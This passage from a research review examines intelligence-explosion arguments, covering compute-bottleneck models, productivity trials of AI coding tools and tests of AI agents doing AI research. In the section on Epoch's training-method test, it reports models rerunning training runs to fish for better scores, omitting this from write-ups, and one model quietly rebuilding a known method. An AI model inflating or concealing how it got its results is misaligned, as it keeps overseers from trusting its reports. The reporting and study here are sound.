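Skeptics have used estimates from other industries instead. Epoch AI pointed to US manufacturing, where one study put σ at about 0.7. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson works out what such values would imply for AI, using the general formula of which Cobb-Douglas is a special case. Economists call it CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

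F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) is defined by σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means a σ below 1. Davidson weights the inputs equally, treats F as the speed of software progress, and sets today's speed, compute and labor each to 1.

If ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), then as labor grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero and the bracket falls to ½. Progress can therefore never exceed (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are. The next table also shows the pace that a thousandfold increase in labor would bring.

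| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 (manufacturing) | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 32 | no limit |

Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. One of his reasons is that AI researchers can work around a shortage of compute in ways a factory can't, such as stopping bad experiments early, making every part of the code more efficient, or improving the tools around a finished model. If any one of these methods needs little compute, researchers can concentrate on it.

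He also doubts that the economic estimates apply to an intelligence explosion. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganize in days. The estimates also don't cover workers who become smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times.

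He also argues from the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet he sees no slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against the manufacturing figure, because the number of researchers was rising quickly and could have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

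Davidson's preferred range for ρ is therefore a judgment about how fast research could possibly go, which he reached by thinking through examples and talking to AI researchers. He grants that a skeptic could accept a low maximum speed. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

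Naam claims that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. In his chart, he credits the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop's strength is the product of three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that a more capable model brings, and the extra capability that more efficient algorithms bring. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

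Their own calibration is less pessimistic than Naam's. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. For the loop to pass the threshold, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. The loop's strength is therefore 9/15, or 0.6, which is too weak to pass the threshold by a factor of about 1.7. Naam's range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so his inputs must together be three to six times less favorable than theirs.

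Growth in software efficiency can't account for much of that gap. It appears in the numerator of the returns to research and in the denominator of the capability gained per unit of efficiency, so it mostly cancels, leaving:

strength = (productivity gain per point) × (points per year due to software) / (growth rate of research effort)

Two estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attribute about half of recent capability growth to software, so correcting that share upward could at most double the estimated strength of the loop. The growth of research effort is less certain, because there are no public figures for the compute that companies spend running AI systems as researchers. If that compute has grown very fast, research effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, and the loop is weaker than estimated.

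The productivity gain per point is the estimate that could most easily be off by a factor of three. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, while Greenblatt guessed that the equivalent speed-up of labor was about 1.55 times. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the staff's figure is more than three times Greenblatt's. It is also unclear what the gain applies to. If the 9% is a gain in engineers' output, and labor supplies only a third of research effort, each point adds just 3% to effort. The loop is then five times too weak, which is the bottom of Naam's range.

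Defensible inputs can therefore produce Naam's figure, but it falls toward the pessimistic end of the range they give. Two of the model's creators, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. A loop in which people still do much of the research may also be a poor guide to one in which AI does all of it.

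### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Most of these estimates use an equation in which a better model is equivalent to more copies of an old one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

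An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two limits the overall pace. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.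 This gives returns of 3.45 for capability.

The second number relies on just fifteen tasks longer than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability returns drop to about 1.4.

When he varied all the inputs together in 200,000 simulations, both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty comes from efficiency. An explosion occurred in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. His four sources give growth rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which on their own would put the efficiency returns between 0.1 and 1.4.

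The model omits experiment compute, the bottleneck that skeptics stress most, so the 49% doesn't account for it. The model also omits complete automation, and it treats AI with better research taste than any person only as an efficiency gain, though some proponents expect such AI to drive the explosion.

### Limits on parallel work

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, illustrates the limit on parallel work with a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

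Better "parallelization technology" would help. Trammell uses this term for whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's tools for running teams of agents do something similar for code. In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. He thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past, but automation could make parallelization technology the scarcer of the two.

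AI research has at least two such limits. First, many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't shorten any single experiment. Second, a million researchers have to avoid pursuing the same plans. AI systems should coordinate more easily than people, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the same logs, but identical copies also share blind spots. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from the easier coordination.

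The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the conventional result stands.
- If it lags behind their number but outpaces technology in general, an explosion still happens, more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

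A low historical estimate of r is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion than a high one is for it. If r is below 1, the loop fades in both Trammell's model and the conventional one, but if r is above 1, the question remains open. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.96, if accurate, would thus settle more than their estimate of 1.89. Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete and that hardly anyone has studied the missing quantity.

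### What past growth rates cannot separate

Labor and compute grew together throughout the period the estimates cover, so Ho and Whitfill's three growth rates for OpenAI fit two explanations equally well. If labor alone drove software progress, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and the loop accelerates on fixed chips. If compute alone drove it, the returns to compute are 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85, and extra researchers would add nothing.

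Compute may also have made some of the software progress possible. Tadepalli's lowest figure for efficiency growth comes from an experiment in which researchers retrained historical model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes contributed a factor of about 2.6. Chan and colleagues accept that such dependence on scale biases estimates of r upward.

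Other flaws make estimates of r too low. Most estimates miss improvements made after a model's initial training, and they can't measure the value of smarter researchers, because the people doing the research didn't become much smarter. They may also count the wrong researchers. Counts based on language model papers exclude the computer vision research behind residual connections, a technique that transformers use, and company staff counts exclude universities. If the omitted research grew more slowly, the true r is higher. Tadepalli notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that growth rate to measure effort would raise his efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. This measure is too broad, since much of the sector's work never reaches a leading model, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which researchers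 are counted.

Most estimates also measure software progress by training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant, though reasoning models may have increased it.

Proponents and skeptics cite the same estimates but disagree about how much a shortage of chips would limit progress. Proponents take the paper-count estimates above 1 and argue that researchers will find ways around the shortage. Skeptics apply a Cobb-Douglas reduction or a CES ceiling to the same estimates. More years of the same data would do little to settle the disagreement while companies keep adding staff and chips together.

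## Randomized trials of programmers using AI

The amount a better model adds to research output is one of the least certain numbers in the loop. Most estimates come from asking people how much AI helps them, whereas a randomized trial measures the effect directly. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the groups should otherwise be similar in skill and task difficulty.

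The first trials found productivity gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which freelancers finished a self-contained programming exercise 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Among 4,867 developers, access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. These results are now dated. InfoQ (2024) reported that the companies ran their trials in 2022 and 2023, with a version of Copilot that was built on GPT-3.5 and suggested code as the programmer typed.

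### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers at METR saw two weaknesses in the earlier work. Exercises are unlike real projects, and counts of finished tasks or lines of code can rise without anyone getting more done, since programmers can split one task into two or use more lines to write the same program. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) therefore used real tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, and defined each task before randomly assigning whether the developer could use AI.

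The 16 developers in METR's trial had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They put the finished code through the project's normal review and reported the hours they had spent, including on changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

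The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, at about two hours each. Tasks took 19% *longer* when developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down and poor evidence of how much. (The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that happened to allow AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% corrects for that.)

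| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

The developers predicted fairly well how long a task would take, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they believed AI made them about 1.25 times as fast, when they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed with it, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

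That gap became as well known as the slowdown, but METR (2026) wrote that it knew of no other study that had surveyed and tested the same people on the same measure. The common claim that programmers overrate AI's help by 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well, the code was large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to what they did accept. The fifth cause was over-optimism, which presumably led developers to use AI where it didn't help. Screen recordings of 74 tasks fit this account, since developers allowed to use AI spent less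 of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the results. Because the study had so few developers, the evidence for any single cause is only suggestive.

Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing to other settings, and said their results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This caveat matters for AI research because a lot of research code is new and short-lived.

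### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

For the ten returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence for a change since the first trial is somewhat stronger. The 2025 estimate and the returning developers' estimate differ by a little over two standard errors if they are treated as independent, though part of that difference could reflect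 which of the original developers chose to come back.

METR called the data from its follow-up trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some posts presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, correctly objected that METR had not claimed this.

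A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way.

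Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can badly distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect.

METR therefore considers its estimates likely lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the bias. Across all developers, the data show a speedup of about 6%, which rises to about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment relies on assumptions, deliberately chosen on the high side, about people and tasks that nobody measured.

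Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks take, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how much time the first task took.

METR listed several ways to change the design, each with a drawback. Higher pay and shorter, more intense experiments might persuade more people to comply. Allowing or forbidding AI for a developer's entire workload would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would drive away even more people who refuse to give up AI. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of task, but it would sacrifice the realism that set the 2025 trial apart.

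METR tried the last of these in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), which also changed the comparison. All participants used AI and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

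Comparing two models is more relevant to an explosion than comparing AI with no AI, because the loop's strength depends on how much each improvement in models adds to research. If the two models were no more than about four points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1.8-fold gain would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point. But that assumes the gain applies to research as a whole, and the pilot covered only one task with a clear numerical goal. Models do better on such tasks than on open-ended ones.

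### Trials outside METR

The largest recent trial avoided refusals by giving participants no choice. Bennett and colleagues registered a one-day experiment at a major Indian IT services firm in August (*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, 2026). The firm removed its employees' AI tools without warning. Of the 6,806 employees randomly assigned, 849 got no AI, 2,977 got GitHub Copilot with a weaker model, and 2,980 got Copilot with stronger models as well. Each participant was to do 14 programming tasks on an internal application whose code had never been public, and hidden tests would score the results. Half the tasks came as exact specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical person, from which participants had to work out what to build.

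The registration lists no results yet, and the choice of tasks will matter when interpreting them. The researchers dropped every task that the strongest model, given the written specification, solved on its first attempt. That makes sense in a study of what people add, but it removes the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR's developers did much the same by holding back such tasks.

A trial in social science comes closer to measuring a whole research process. Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

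This is weak evidence that AI doesn't speed up finished research. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, and 35% of the control group used AI for data analysis anyway, compared with 42% of those given free access. The trial also followed researchers who had chosen to adopt agents. They produced more research than nonadopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But more productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner, so this comparison, unlike the randomized one, can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

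Programmers who save time with AI can also learn less. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a trial of 52 developers in which AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. Trials that measure only completion time don't capture this loss. It could be considerable in research, where understanding one experiment helps in choosing the next.

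Averaging these trials' results would mean little because the trials measure such different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on coding assistants, while a study typically uses five.

### From faster tasks to faster research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes that it took about half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median answer among people he asked (Kwa 2026). If AI makes coding ten times as fast and helps with nothing else, his formulas make a researcher 1.8 times as productive when coding and other work must go together in fixed proportions, 3.2 times under a Cobb-Douglas function, and 5.5 times when extra code can easily make up for less of everything else (an elasticity of 2). So even a perfect measurement of coding speed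 would leave the gain in research uncertain by a factor of three.

Kwa also used METR's 2025 data to check whether AI makes code longer. Ten developers had completed some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when it was allowed. The trial measured time per task, so it did not count the extra lines as extra output, whereas a company that tracks lines of code would.

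People also choose different tasks once AI makes some of them faster to do. METR's 2026 survey gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't very important to the project. The 349 technical workers surveyed gave a median estimate of 3x for how much AI sped up their tasks. Their median estimates for how much it increased the value of the work they produced were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording of the question.

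This complicates METR's argument that its follow-up gives a lower bound. Some of the 20-hour tasks that developers withheld from the study may be ones nobody would do by hand. Including them would raise the measured time savings, but much of that increase would come from work of little value. The estimates are therefore more reliable as lower bounds on speed than on useful output.

Faster coding also creates work for other people, most visibly in code review. The best evidence for this comes from non-randomized studies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so gains in coding did not fully carry over into software output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* covers more than 100,000 developers and finds that successive AI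 tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that ordered its developers to double their output. They had nearly done so after ten months, but by then the company had more code than its reviewers could handle. Developers in these studies mostly chose when and how much to use AI, so estimates of the gains' size are less reliable than the finding that the gains shrink before the work is finished.

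AI researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, a delay that ordinary programming largely lacks. METR's open-source tasks took about two hours and did not depend on large training runs, but an AI researcher may finish the code for an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for chips or results. The researcher can do other work in the meantime, but if AI helps everyone prepare experiments faster, the wait for chips gets longer. By Greenblatt's formula, speeding up *all* of a company's research labor by 1.8 times on the same chips would make algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Trials that randomize compute could test such assumptions, but so far they have only been proposed.

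### How the 2025 slowdown entered the argument

The result was easy to cite because it contradicted both the experts and the developers in the trial. Fortune compared working without AI to the tortoise that beats the hare, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* presents the trial as its starkest example of results falling short of expectations.

In the debate about AI research, doubters used METR's 2025 trial mainly to challenge what AI companies' staff say about their own productivity. When Anthropic researchers estimated that the model Opus 4.5 made their research two to three times as fast, a commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan cited the trial and rejected the estimate. The commenter would have been surprised by a true gain of more than 50%. The gap between perceived and actual speed in METR's trial does not by itself justify a limit of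 50%. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5, they actually worked between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. The whole range would fall below 1.5 only if they misjudged AI more than METR's developers did, or if much of the time they saved was on unimportant work.

People who expected larger gains replied that the tools had changed. A developer from the trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown in early 2025 was believable but had become "much much harder to believe" within months. A reader of the newsletter thezvi argued that METR had measured clock time while developers were judging their own effort, and noted that the developers had not run agents in the background. The point about background agents was fair, and METR later ran into this problem in its follow-up. The argument about clock time is weaker,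 because METR used the developers' own reports of time spent on each task, and waiting for AI took only about 4% of their time.

Neither a slowdown nor a large speedup among human programmers shows whether the loop would fade once AI does the research itself.

Later results have made the slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but they also cast some doubt on whether people can now accurately report how much AI helps them. In METR's 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 gap between perceived and measured speedup and corrected for it, which would mean that the other groups were still overestimating.

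## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

Faster programming is not enough for an intelligence explosion if people still have to come up with the ideas and judge the results. In the second half of 2026, several groups therefore gave AI systems research problems and compared their work with that of humans. The outcomes ranged from outright rejection of the AI systems' work to AI systems outperforming recruited experts.

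### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two studies awaiting review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The studies were not yet public, so an agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data loses accuracy because the data have changed.

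For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had rented GPUs, access to the open web and $3,000 for its own AI use. Researchers who wrote the original studies then graded the papers as conference reviewers. One paper got 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other got 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the agent software. This was a surprise, since nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

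The agents' judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own early ideas, but the agents dropped these after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer of their drafts never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their AI budget unused.

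The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, credits the idea for the method to co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. Bias probably doesn't explain the verdicts, because both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software also produced similar failures.

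A bigger problem is that no human tried to answer either question in six days. The original research took months and far more GPU time. The study shows that the agents fell well short of a finished human paper, but not how they compare with a good researcher given the same six days.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which had a more definite target. The agent had to invent a method of post-training (the training a model gets after learning from a large body of text) that beat a strong existing baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

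Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, or 35% without correcting for how much slower it made training. This gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a better top score, and their transcripts show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, the agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results. If people have to check every AI result for this kind of inflation, they lose some of the time that AI saves them.

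Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So besides lacking ideas, the models struggled to make a known idea work.

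The 15% is not a share of human ability. Epoch chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and many human attempts at a new training method fail. No human team took the test with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same baseline, and one that did might well have fallen short too.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave people and AI the same budget. It tested one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem.

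Their eight tasks are secret, but they published a similar one. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict clean text in all nine languages as well as possible.

The model under test only describes experiments in words, so that its research taste can be measured separately from its coding ability. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

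The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

For leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' final results, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The multiplier can grow faster than quality if scores level off late in an attempt, because a slightly better result is then worth many GPU-hours. The three-month figure therefore describes savings in compute, not the rate at which AI's discoveries are improving.

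Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined existing methods, a few modified one, and none contained an invented component. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them, 8% modified them, and none contained an invented component. Tasks of this size apparently don't require invention, so the results don't show whether AI or human experts are better at it.

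The experts did have one clear advantage. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was less able to tell progress from luck.

### Tests of judgment alone

Other tests measure how well models judge or write research proposals, without running experiments. In TASTE, Anthropic asks models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers about 77% of the time, so a model with their judgment would score about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published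 in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

Both tests score a model by how much it agrees with people. A model with better ideas than researchers in the field would also score badly, so the results become harder to interpret as models improve.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes both planning research projects and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in October. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, 2026).

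### Why the results differ

The three main tests differ in several ways at once.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye | Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A publishable answer to an open question | A new method that beats a baseline | The best score on a fixed measure |
| Who did the coding | The agent | The agent | A separate agent |
| Knew the answer | No | No, but newer models probably did | No |
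| Budget | Six days, hundreds of GPU-hours | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours within five days |
| Compared with | Human papers that took months | One successful human method | Best expert attempt on the same budget |
| Result | Both papers rejected | 15% of the human gain at best | 2.3 times the expert's compute efficiency |

Clear goals explain some of the gap. On four of their tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out how to measure progress themselves. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could always see their scores and would presumably also have done worse without them.

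Whether the model also does the coding seems to matter little. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it designed and coded the experiments, and 0.84 when it only designed them. But these tasks used a single chip. Coding may still constrain larger projects, since the models Epoch tested had trouble implementing SDPO even when they knew how it worked.

A shortage of compute can't explain the failures, because Epoch's agents had 75 times as much chip time as TasteVal allows, and the agents in the conference study left money unspent. Differences in the human comparison probably explain more. TasteVal compared agents with experts who had 40 GPU-hours, while the other two tests compared them with finished work that had already succeeded.

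The results also come from different models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, did slightly worse than the experts on TasteVal, and the 2.3 figure is for the later Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Fable 5's failure on Epoch's test may understate what Anthropic's models could do at the time.

### Taste as a substitute for compute

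A researcher with better taste skips uninformative experiments and learns more from the rest, so they need fewer experiments per discovery. In the growth model, taste multiplies experiment compute, so halving the GPU-hours needed for each result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

In Davidson's formula, the cap on the speed of research is proportional to effective experiment compute, which rises with better research taste. With the manufacturing value of σ, about 0.7, doubling taste raises the cap from just under 6 times today's pace to about 11 times. If each generation of AI has better taste than the last, the cap keeps rising even with the same number of chips, so the compute objection depends on how far taste can improve.

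Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain itself. On TasteVal, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point adds about 15% to effective experiment compute. If AI directs every experiment and companies spend nothing on human researchers, the loop sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result is therefore little evidence about the period before full automation.

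Jaffe and Sherburn also tried the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They call both exercises naive extrapolations. Both exercises assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on a single chip. The forecasting exercise also assumes that skill at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, improves equally fast.

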